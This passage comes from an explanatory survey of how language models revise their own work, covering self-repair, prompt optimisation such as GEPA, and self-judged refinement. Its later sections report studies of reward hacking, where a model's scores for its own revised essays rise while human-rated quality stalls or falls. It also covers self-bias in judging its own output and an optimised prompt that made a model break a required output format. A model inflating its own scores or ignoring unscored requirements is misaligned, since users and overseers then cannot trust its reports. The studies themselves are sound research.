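| 3 | not applicable | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

An earlier study had compared debate with a vote among three answers, which made debate look slightly better. But two rounds of debate use nine responses, and a vote among nine responses beat debate by 5.2 points, or about 69 questions. Debate also had longer prompts, so matching the two methods by tokens instead of responses would have widened the gap.

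Huang and colleagues argue that debate is another way of reaching agreement, in which the models settle on an answer by discussion instead of by vote. The result doesn't carry over to essays or long programs, where there are no matching answers to count.

### Self-repair

For code, the usual form of revision is self-repair, which adds information from running the program:

1. The model writes a program.
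2. Software runs the program on a set of tests, and the loop stops if it passes them all.
3. If it fails, the software returns an error message, such as a crash report or an input that gave the wrong output.
4. The model explains in words why the program failed.
5. The model writes a corrected program, and the process returns to step 2.

Reflexion's programming loop is a variant in which the model also writes the tests.

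*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early revision method called Self-Debugging, in which the model explains its own code line by line and compares the explanation with the question. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging, after the habit of explaining code to a toy duck. In one example, the model has to find which customers in a database have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. Its first query selects orders that are on the road or shipped. When it explains the query, the model finds the mismatch and changes "or" to "and". The new query returns an empty table, because no single order can have both statuses. On its third try, the model looks up the customers with each status separately and keeps those on both lists.

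Codex's score on database questions rose from 81.3% to 84.1%, although there were no tests to run. It didn't improve when the model's own feedback said only whether the query was right or wrong. When GPT-4 translated programs from C++ to Python, test results and explanations raised its score from 77.3% to 90.4%, but it reached at most 78.4% when it couldn't run the code.

Chen and colleagues also report that debugging one draft matched a vote among 16 drafts on the database questions. The real saving is smaller than 16 to 1, because the model must also produce output to explain the question, explain the query and judge the query. Debugging probably still saves output, since one round was usually enough.

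Feedback can also come from tools other than tests. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model answers a question, writes search queries to check the answer, reads the results, and then writes a critique and a correction. It can repeat this up to three times. The table shows ChatGPT's exact-match scores on 500 questions from each of three sets of factual questions.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
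|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Majority vote, 10 samples | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| CRITIC without the search engine | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| CRITIC | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

On AmbigNQ and HotpotQA, CRITIC beat voting over ten samples, probably because voting can't supply a fact the model lacks. Most of CRITIC's gain disappeared without the search engine. The two methods didn't use equal resources, however, since one correction could involve up to seven exchanges with the search engine.

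Gou and colleagues also compared corrections with new answers. CRITIC used the answer key to revise only wrong answers, and the other method used it to keep the best of several new ones. CRITIC won by 8.7 points on AmbigNQ and 2.3 on HotpotQA but lost by 1.1 on TriviaQA.

### Repair against fresh samples

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones, allowing each method the same total number of drafts and repairs. For example, ten drafts with one repair each were compared with 20 fresh drafts. The paper tested Code Llama (a 13-billion-parameter open model), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder set that includes competition questions.

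The gains from repair over fresh sampling were modest and uneven. With the best settings, they were at most 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, and at most 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS. These are relative gains, so an 8% gain would raise a pass rate of 50% to 54%. With small budgets, repair often did no better than sampling and sometimes worse.

Counting only the programs leaves out the explanations that the models also write, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis by counting all the tokens the models wrote. The overall pattern held, although repair looked somewhat less useful when the system worked through one draft at a time.

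Much of the difficulty lay in the explanations of what was wrong with the code. In one problem, a program had to name the election candidate with more votes than any other. The faulty program required more than half of all the votes, so when the leader had 4 of 11, it printed "Runoff!" instead of the leader's name. GPT-4's explanation was that the program should accept half or more. That change would not have helped, because the program's threshold was 5 and the leader had only 4.

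Better explanations made repairs succeed much more often. Code Llama's repairs on HumanEval succeeded 9.1% of the time with its own explanations and 39.3% of the time with GPT-4's. The researchers then asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 by people. The participants could see two of GPT-4's explanations while they worked, so they had some help from the model.

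Whether a repair to a given program succeeded could depend almost entirely on which explanation the model received. For one program, all 25 of GPT-4's repair attempts failed when it used one of its own explanations, and all 25 succeeded when it used another. Generating more repairs from a bad explanation therefore does little good.

### Small models and larger ones

Two 2026 studies of self-repair reached different conclusions, and model size seems to be part of the reason. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. If its first program failed, each model got up to eight retries. In one condition it saw only the original problem again, and in another it saw its failed program and the test output. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave larger models five attempts on HumanEval.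 The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model | Test | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | MBPP+ | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | MBPP+ | 59.8% | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | MBPP+ | 70.9% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 67.1% | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | HumanEval | 75.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | HumanEval | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
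| Llama 3.3 70B | HumanEval | 82.9% | 90.9% | 93.3% |

The choice of baseline matters in the top row, where the 1.5B model scored 12.2 points higher with repair than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts.

Verma also tested a placebo, in which the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, but no test output. The placebo did about as well as real feedback at all three model sizes, so these models got little or nothing from the error details. Seeing the failed program also made the models copy it, which Verma calls anchoring. Between 33% and 68% of retries that included the program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. Asking the model to reflect on the failure before rewriting reduced the copying, but for the 1.5B model, reflection used 5.5 times as many output tokens as fresh attempts and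 still scored 6.1 points lower.

For the larger models, repair matched or beat fresh attempts, but the margins were small. Llama 3.3 70B's lead of 2.4 points is four problems. Arimbur also ran repair with greedy decoding and fresh attempts at a temperature of 0.8, so the difference isn't due to feedback alone.

Arimbur reports that repair always used fewer tokens than sampling, with 112,000 against 231,000 for the 70B model. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the sampling figure appears to cover five programs for each of the 164 problems, at about 280 tokens per program. If sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed only an estimated 250 programs, or roughly 70,000 tokens, which is fewer than repair used.

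### Reasoning models and agents

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with chains of revised ones in reasoning models, which can already revise their work within a single answer. The models were Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Independent solutions still did better on competition maths, with the answer chosen by majority vote, and on programming problems, with the best program chosen using tests.

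To find the reason, the researchers gave the revision chains the same vote or tests, which narrowed the gap on code but did not close it. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of the programming problems with 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each one and 62.2% without it, so the length of the context did not explain the gap either.

The remaining explanation was that the models stopped exploring. On one maths question whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in its seventh solution, then gave the same answer in almost the same words in its eighth. For every model tested, solutions in a chain resembled each other more than independent solutions did. On the maths problems, just asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find mistakes in its previous answer.

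Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens. Models reasoned far less when they could see earlier answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually used fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens per solution. Revision therefore used less computation, which may explain part of the gap.

Gu and colleagues improved the feedback by giving the models the errors from every test, including the hidden ones used for scoring. Two of the three models then did about as well with revision as with independent solutions. Users would not normally have those hidden tests, so this result is an upper limit for revision.

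An experiment with agents had a similar result, but with a clearer advantage for revision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands, such as building software or recovering a damaged database. Each method had five attempts. In the refinement condition, the agent read a summary of its previous attempt before starting the next one in a fresh environment, much as in Reflexion. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

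| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Five independent attempts, no tests | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Five successive attempts, no tests | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Five independent attempts, with tests | 84.8 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| Five successive attempts, with tests | 90.4 | 93.3 | 77.6 | 87.1 |

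Without tests, each model had to choose the best of its own independent attempts, and this still beat refinement for all three models. Refinement did better for all three when tests were available. Doubling the budget to ten attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 did not change which method did better in either case.

Tests also improved independent sampling by about ten points, which reflects how often the models failed to recognise a successful attempt. The same tests guided refinement and scored it, so the bottom rows apply to someone who already has a complete test for the job. The budget counts attempts rather than tokens, so it ignores differences in their length.

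### Mixing samples with revision

A system can combine the two methods. Olausson and colleagues varied how GPT-4 split its attempts between drafts and repairs on APPS. Ten drafts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 fresh drafts, while two drafts with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 fresh drafts. Adding drafts helped all three models, but adding repairs to each draft usually didn't help enough to justify the extra computation. More drafts raise the chance that at least one is close enough to correct for a repair to fix it.

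Self-Debugging also worked better when combined with choosing among several drafts. On MBPP, Codex solved 61.4% of problems with a single draft and at most 70.8% after debugging it. Choosing among ten drafts gave 72.2% without debugging, and debugging the chosen program raised this to 75.6%.

Gu and colleagues describe two later systems built on this idea. S\* writes several programs in parallel, debugs each one and then selects the best. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for scientific and algorithmic discovery, combines many parallel candidates with repeated changes to earlier ones. Arimbur describes REx, which decides at each step whether to repair an existing program or write a new one. It uses Thompson sampling, which tries each option about as often as that option seems likely to be the best.

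A few rounds of revision can give much of the benefit. Arimbur found that two rounds of repair captured 76% to 95% of the gain from four, and in Verma's experiments about half of the gain from eight retries came in the first two. Starting every fresh sample from an earlier chain of revisions is a worse way to combine revising with resampling. Gu and colleagues found that seeing earlier solutions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash when it wrote one new program, but a larger group of programs did better when the model wrote them all from scratch.

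### When revising wins

Revision can help most when a fresh attempt rarely succeeds. If each fresh attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success only 18% of the time, so a single repair that works one time in five is better than all ten. On competition-level APPS problems, GPT-3.5's repairs succeeded only 1.5% of the time, but the best mixture of drafts and repairs still beat fresh sampling by up to 34%. There were only 60 such problems, however. GPT-4 also gained more on harder problems.

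Revising beats trying again only if the model is good enough to use the feedback, however hard the problem is. Code Llama gained less from revising as the problems got harder, and in Verma's experiments the weakest models lost the most from seeing their failed programs.

Revision also depends on how informative the errors are. Arimbur found that models repaired about 77% of the HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name and about 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong result. An undefined-name error shows where the fault is, but after a wrong result the model may have to rethink the whole program. Without an outside check, refinement did worse than independent attempts, even with the agents tested in 2026.

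Revision has an even larger advantage when an answer is long and mostly right. Suppose a program has 20 parts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A fresh attempt gets all 20 right 0.9^20 ≈ 12% of the time, and at least one of two fresh attempts succeeds 23% of the time. If tests instead identify the faulty parts and the model fixes each of them 90% of the time without touching the rest, each part is right 99% of the time after one round of revision, and the whole program is right 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of the time.

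Many successful repairs start from nearly correct work. When Self-Debugging fixed programs on MBPP and the C++ translation task, 60% to 70% of the successes started from a program that ran, gave the wrong output and was already very close to a correct one. Models tend to keep most of a draft when they revise it, which makes revision less useful if the basic approach is wrong. In that case, a fresh attempt is the better use of a model call.

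## How do these methods differ from improving a fixed prompt?

A refinement round and a fresh attempt both use model calls to answer a single question. Someone with many similar questions can instead use model calls once to improve the instructions, then reuse those instructions for every question.

### What each approach changes

| Approach | What changes | When feedback comes in | Cost per question | What carries over to new questions |
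|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a fixed prompt | The instructions for every input | Before use, on practice examples | One call, often with a longer prompt | The improved instructions |
| Program-aided prompting | Who does the calculation | Never, in the basic form | One call and one program run | Nothing |
| Self-Refine | One answer | After each draft | Two more calls per round | Nothing |
| Reflexion | The agent's notes on one task | After each failed attempt | Another full attempt and a note after each failure | Nothing, in the original version |

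These approaches can overlap, because PAL and Self-Refine both rely on fixed prompts that better wording could improve.

### Propose, score and keep the best

Automatic prompt improvement is a search in which a model writes the candidates:

1. A developer supplies a starting prompt and some practice questions with known answers.
2. The model proposes new versions of the prompt.
3. Software runs each version on the practice questions and scores the answers.
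4. The best versions survive, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. The winning prompt stays fixed from then on.

The search needs an answer key. Relying on one was the flaw in many early claims about self-correction, but it is legitimate here if the final test uses different questions, because the key then shapes the instructions without leaking information about the test.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), an early method for improving prompts by generating and selecting instructions. APE's instructions matched or outperformed human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, which shows the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one.

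A score shows which prompt did better but not why. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, identify this as the limit of APE. It may also explain why, in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), OPRO's successive prompts mostly kept the original meaning and improved slowly. Adding written criticism risks overfitting. In the same comparison, a method called APO improved the prompt in its first step by adding general guidance, but its later edits fit particular examples so closely that they sometimes lowered the score.

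### One sentence against six extra calls

Self-Refine's constrained-generation task asks for text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made it clear that every concept had to appear. Huang and colleagues suspected that refinement helped only because it supplied an instruction the first prompt should have included, so they added one sentence to that prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts". The table shows how well ChatGPT's answers covered the concepts.

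| Version | First answer (one call) | After refinement (seven calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Published Self-Refine scores | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Rerun with the original prompts | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Rerun with the added sentence | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Adding a sentence to the prompt raised the score by 28.8 points without any extra model calls. Refining the answers from the original prompt raised the score by 8.1 points and took six extra calls. Refining the answers from the improved prompt lowered their score by 6.7 points.

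The new sentence in the prompt also changed the task slightly. It asks for a paragraph, which has more room for 30 concepts than the single sentence requested in Self-Refine's examples. The extra room may account for some of the 28.8 points, and for some of the later loss if the old refinement prompts pushed the model back towards shorter text. Either way, results on this task no longer support the claim that a model improves by criticising itself.

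Huang and colleagues argue that the same test should apply wherever a requirement is easy to state, such as that code should be efficient or a review should be positive. They tested only this one task, so they did not refute Self-Refine's results on code. They advise researchers to put the complete task description in the first prompt and to spend as much effort on that prompt as on the revision prompts.

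### Paying once or paying per question

Suppose a developer spends 1,000 calls once to find a better prompt. A refinement round takes two calls, so the same 1,000 calls would pay for one round on 500 questions. If improving the prompt takes *C* calls, and each question would otherwise get *r* rounds, the costs are equal at

$$N = \frac{C}{2r}$$

questions. With four rounds per question, *N* is only 125. After that point, the better prompt is cheaper.

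The formula leaves out prompt length. An improved prompt is often much longer than the original, and the model reads all of it on every call. The formula also applies only if both approaches fix the same errors, and often they don't.

### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines automatic prompt improvement with written reflection like Reflexion's, but the lesson goes into a lasting prompt instead of a note for the next attempt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe this loop:

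1. The search starts with a short prompt and two sets of examples, one for feedback and one for validation.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs it on three feedback examples.
3. It collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search missed.
4. A model reads all this along with the current prompt and writes a new prompt.
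5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples. If the average score goes up, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

Many systems have several prompts, for example one for writing a search query and one for summarising the results. GEPA rewrites one of them at a time.

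In the HotpotQA system, one prompt produces the second search query. The original prompt was a single line telling the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's version fills about a page and tells the model to look for what the first search missed, not to paraphrase the question. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the Madeira archipelago, the model should search for the archipelago.

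The Madeira example probably came from a practice question. GEPA always instructs the reflecting model to write down niche facts about the task, because the model may not have them later. These facts help if they come up again, but otherwise they only make the prompt longer.

Step 2 depends on which prompt GEPA picks. Always picking the one with the best average can trap the search, so GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on particular examples. Suppose the pool has three prompts and the validation set has four questions:

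| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| C | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question. A has the best or joint-best score on three questions and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has a lower average, but only B leads to a right answer on question 4, and a rewrite of B may do the same.

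Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite with the greedy rule of always rewriting the best one. They tested both on four tasks using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The starting prompts had an average score of 48.8. The greedy rule raised it to 54.9, and GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3.

Reflexion adds a note to its memory without checking that the note helps, whereas GEPA keeps a rewritten prompt only if it scores better. GEPA's first check uses three examples and is weak, but its validation set is a much stronger test.

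### GEPA against training and other optimisers

The main experiment with Qwen3 8B included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, and MIPROv2, which searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, with search | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
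| Finding documents to check a claim (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Answering without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and GRPO scored higher on AIME. GEPA also used far fewer runs, between 1,839 and 7,051 per task compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Its 19-point lead on HotpotQA is about 57 of 300 questions, but its lead on LiveBench is less than one question, so that result is a tie.

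GRPO may not have been a strong baseline here. After 24,000 runs it had gained one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands. GEPA also received more information per run. On HotpotQA and HoVer, its feedback listed the documents the system had missed, while GRPO learned from a score. GEPA's main advantage is that it can use such feedback, so the comparison is fair in that sense. It shows that reflection learns more from a few thousand runs but leaves open which method would do better with a much larger budget.

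OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0 across the same six tasks with the starting prompts. The average rose to 58.7 with MIPROv2 and to 59.1 with TextGrad, which edits prompts using written criticism. It rose to 65.2 with GEPA, whose runs for all six tasks cost $86. The prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad did when optimizing prompts for GPT-4.1 mini directly. An improved prompt can therefore work on another model as well as on new questions.

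On competition maths, the system makes one call per question, so GEPA's 1,839 runs use about as many calls as one refinement round on 920 questions. The test had 30 problems, so a search like this makes financial sense only if similar questions keep coming.

### Gains that depend on the starting prompt

Most later tests of GEPA come from researchers presenting a rival method. Two studies from October 2026 do not propose an optimiser, which makes them more useful as checks.

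Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. On 250 competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from writing final answers in a form that the scoring program could read, while Qwen solved more problems than before.

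On 500 HotpotQA questions, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because the task was different. The 2025 system had to find the right documents, and much of GEPA's prompt was advice about searching. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, so there was no searching to improve. In a pilot that began with a carefully hand-written prompt, neither GEPA nor a second optimiser, SkillOpt, found a better one.

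Small validation sets can also make a useless change look like progress. Suppose *k* candidate prompts are all exactly as good as the original. The best of them will still appear better by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2 \ln k},$$

where *n* is the number of validation questions and *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference in score on each question. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, *σ* was 0.181, *n* was 100 and *k* was 9, which gives 0.0181 × 2.10 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt gained only 1.3 points in validation and then lost 0.8 on the test. On maths, the same calculation gives 3.4 points, and the observed gain of 6.0 largely held up on new problems. Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, since successive prompts resemble one another and are not independent draws.

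In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) used the prompt optimizer GEPA to improve a HotpotQA prompt that told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to reply with only a JSON object. GEPA raised the share of exactly correct answers from 19.3% to 53.6%, but its prompts also led the model to reason before writing the JSON, against the original instruction. In 27.5% of cases, the model reached the 200-token limit on replies before it gave an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every reply contained an answer and accuracy rose to 62.2%.

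The model still broke the rule about replying only in JSON, which would matter to any software that expects that format. The score depended only on the answer, so the optimiser was never penalised for this. Han and Kim did not test reasoning by itself, but much of the gain probably came from letting the model reason. If so, a person could have achieved that part of the gain by adding one sentence to the prompt, as with the missing instruction in Self-Refine.

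Optimizing a prompt that is already strong can also lower its score. Vassilyev and colleagues tried GEPA on agent and judging tasks with two small models. It raised the score in five of eight comparisons and lowered it in the other three, all on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code. GPT-5.4 Nano's score on the harder AppWorld tasks fell from 75.8 to 66.7. They were promoting a different method and used GEPA's lightest setting, so a longer search might have done better.

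### Changing the search

GEPA spends most of its runs on validation, because every prompt that passes the three-example test goes through the whole validation set. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) separates generating prompts from validating them. Its system first builds a pool of 100 prompts using only small groups of training questions, and any prompt that improves on the one it was revised from can itself be revised. The system then fully validates 20 of the 100, while GEPA validated 30 in the paper's tests. Two versions of the system improved on the starting prompt by up to 11.2 points, and one or the other had the top score in seven of ten comparisons. Choosing which prompts to validate at random did about as well as using a trained predictor.

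Another option is to train the model that writes the prompts. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters. They rewarded each rewrite by how much it improved the score. Rewarding the final score would have given 0.7 to an edit that took a prompt from 80% to 70%, but only 0.6 to one that took a prompt from 30% to 60%. On questions about five databases, the starting prompt scored 57.2, GEPA scored 62.8 and the trained model scored 67.3. GPT-5 scored 65.2 when it wrote the prompts in the same search without special training.

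Prompt improvement and training can also run together. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on older competition problems while using the same runs to rewrite its prompts. On a harder set of problems, the model scored 45.1% with both and 38.8% with training alone. Rewriting prompts without training also did worse than the combination. This fits GEPA's loss to GRPO on AIME, since skill at long derivations is probably hard to write down as instructions.

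### Using a better prompt and revision together

In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) used both approaches, with GPT-5 writing programs for four benchmarks. They first improved a shared prompt on practice problems, then froze it and let the model refine each test program in up to three steps, without access to the answers. The model could see some similar solved examples and the results of running its program. A revision replaced the program only if it passed automatic checks and the model judged that the evidence supported the change.

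| Percentage of programs correct | Starting prompt | GEPA's prompt | HERO's prompt | HERO's prompt with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (database queries) | 59.4 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| BigCodeBench (Python) | 47.9 | 50.1 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| DSCodeBench (data science) | 44.7 | 52.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| CypherBench (graph database queries) | 74.0 | 78.7 | 85.5 | 89.9 |

HERO's prompt added 7.6 points on average, and refinement added another 2.0, more than half of which came from CypherBench. Gains from refinement were harder to get because it came second, after the new prompt had already dealt with many of the recurring errors. The main results do not include refinement from the starting prompt, so they don't show which approach would do more by itself.

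The prompt search on BigCodeBench had a budget of 5,400 runs. If each refinement step takes one call for the rewrite and one for the judgement, three steps take six calls per question, and refinement would match the search budget at 900 questions. The test set had 637 questions, so refining the answers to all of them would take fewer calls than the search budget.

Rewriting a prompt, like rewriting an answer, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On BIRD, the changes that HERO accepted fixed about three answers for each one they broke, compared with 1.5 for GEPA. Lu and colleagues credit this partly to showing the model successful programs as well as failed ones, so that it can preserve what works.

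A better prompt can also improve the revision loop. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a reviewer model gives feedback on an agent's tool calls. After the prompt optimizer GEPA rewrote the reviewer's prompt, lengthening it from 358 to 1,599 tokens, the system's two test scores rose from 91.0% to 92.5% and from 87.6% to 90.4%.

### Recurring errors and one-off errors

Writing a known requirement into the prompt is easier and works better than relying on an optimiser. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), a model scored 24.8% on one task when the prompt left out needed details. The optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2 raised this to 42.6% and 45.5%, but the complete prompt scored 94.1%.

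Automatic prompt improvement suits recurring errors whose causes are still unknown, provided there are enough scored examples to learn from. In one of the GEPA experiments, GPT-4o wrote programs for an unfamiliar AMD chip. With up to ten refinements per program, guided by compiler errors and speed measurements, it used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity. With a single prompt from GEPA, the same refining agent reached 26.85%. The comparison favors GEPA, because its prompt was optimized on the same programs with help from the chip's manuals. But every program required the same knowledge of the chip, which the model lacked and, without the prompt, had to rediscover each time.

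Revision suits errors that differ from case to case, especially when a test or an error message can expose them. It also suits tasks with only a few questions, or with no scored examples for testing prompts. Suppose a company has a model write thousands of database queries a month. If the model keeps treating sales figures as if they included tax, a correction belongs in the prompt. If one query fails because a single table spells a column name differently, the model can repair it using the database's error message. Adding that spelling to the prompt would make every other call longer without improving the results.

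## What happens when a model judges its own revisions?

A prompt optimiser such as GEPA keeps a rewritten prompt only if it scores better on questions with known answers. An essay or a translation has no answer key, so in a loop like Self-Refine the model that wrote a draft also judges whether the next one is better. If it judges poorly, extra rounds can raise the scores it gives while the text stays the same or gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means doing well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track.

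### How a score can outrun quality

Suppose the model's score for a draft is *s* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is the draft's true quality and *e* is the model's error in judging it. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft favours good drafts, but it also favours overrated ones. If *q* and *e* vary independently and both follow a bell curve, the share of a gain in score that is real is, on average,

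$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where the two variances measure how much quality and error differ between drafts. If errors vary as much as quality does, half of the gain is real, so a score that climbs from 6 to 8 means that quality rose from 6 to 7.

Random errors like these waste effort, but quality still goes up. In a refinement loop, the errors are probably not random. The same model writes and judges, so the writer tends to produce whatever the judge overrates, and each rewrite follows the judge's comments. If the judge overrates ornate vocabulary, its comments will lead to more of it, and after a few rounds the essay can have a higher score even though it is worse to read.

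### Five rounds on a college essay

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both an author and a judge, with separate instructions for each role:

1. The judge read the essay, commented on it and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, and then overall.
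2. The author rewrote the essay using the comments and scores.
3. The two steps repeated until the essay had gone through five rewrites.

The researchers ran every essay under four settings, which varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. This produced 92 chains of essays each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays against the same rubric. Three people graded each essay, and no grader saw two versions from the same chain, so they could not reward an essay for having improved.

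GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave similar scores to the original essays. Over the rounds of revision, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human graders saw no improvement after the first rewrite, or saw the essays get worse towards the end.

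Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay in a fresh conversation, where its scores couldn't influence later drafts. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so a bias toward its own prose can't be the only cause of the drift.

The history shared by the author and judge seems to matter. When both saw the same number of earlier rounds, the scores drifted apart, more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that identical context leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same ways. That is plausible, but each setting had only 23 chains per model, so a gap may exist even where it wasn't significant.

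GPT-4's scores diverged less from the human scores. They were higher in the middle rounds, but the human scores were rising again by the end, so GPT-4's later rewrites may have helped.

### Measuring self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, gave the tendency of a model to overrate its own output a name, self-bias, and a formula. For *n* outputs, with $\hat\theta_i$ as the model's score for output *i* and $\theta_i$ as its true quality,

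$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right).$$

An unbiased judge has an average error of zero. But lopsided errors can also average zero, for example when a few large overestimates cancel many small underestimates, so the researchers calculated a second measure, skewness, which runs from 0 (symmetrical) to 1 (every error on the same side).

The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE on translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, writing sentences that had to use about 30 given concepts, and solving competition maths problems. Each model refined its outputs for up to ten rounds. All six showed self-bias, which generally grew with more rounds.

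A translation loses one point for each minor error and five for each major error, and scores range from 0 (perfect) to −25. The main analysis used an automatic quality measure. For each of three models, a graduate student also marked 50 Yoruba translations from the start and 50 from the tenth round. The table shows self-bias measured against the student's marks.

| Model | Bias, first draft | Bias, round 10 | Skewness, first draft | Skewness, round 10 |
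|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
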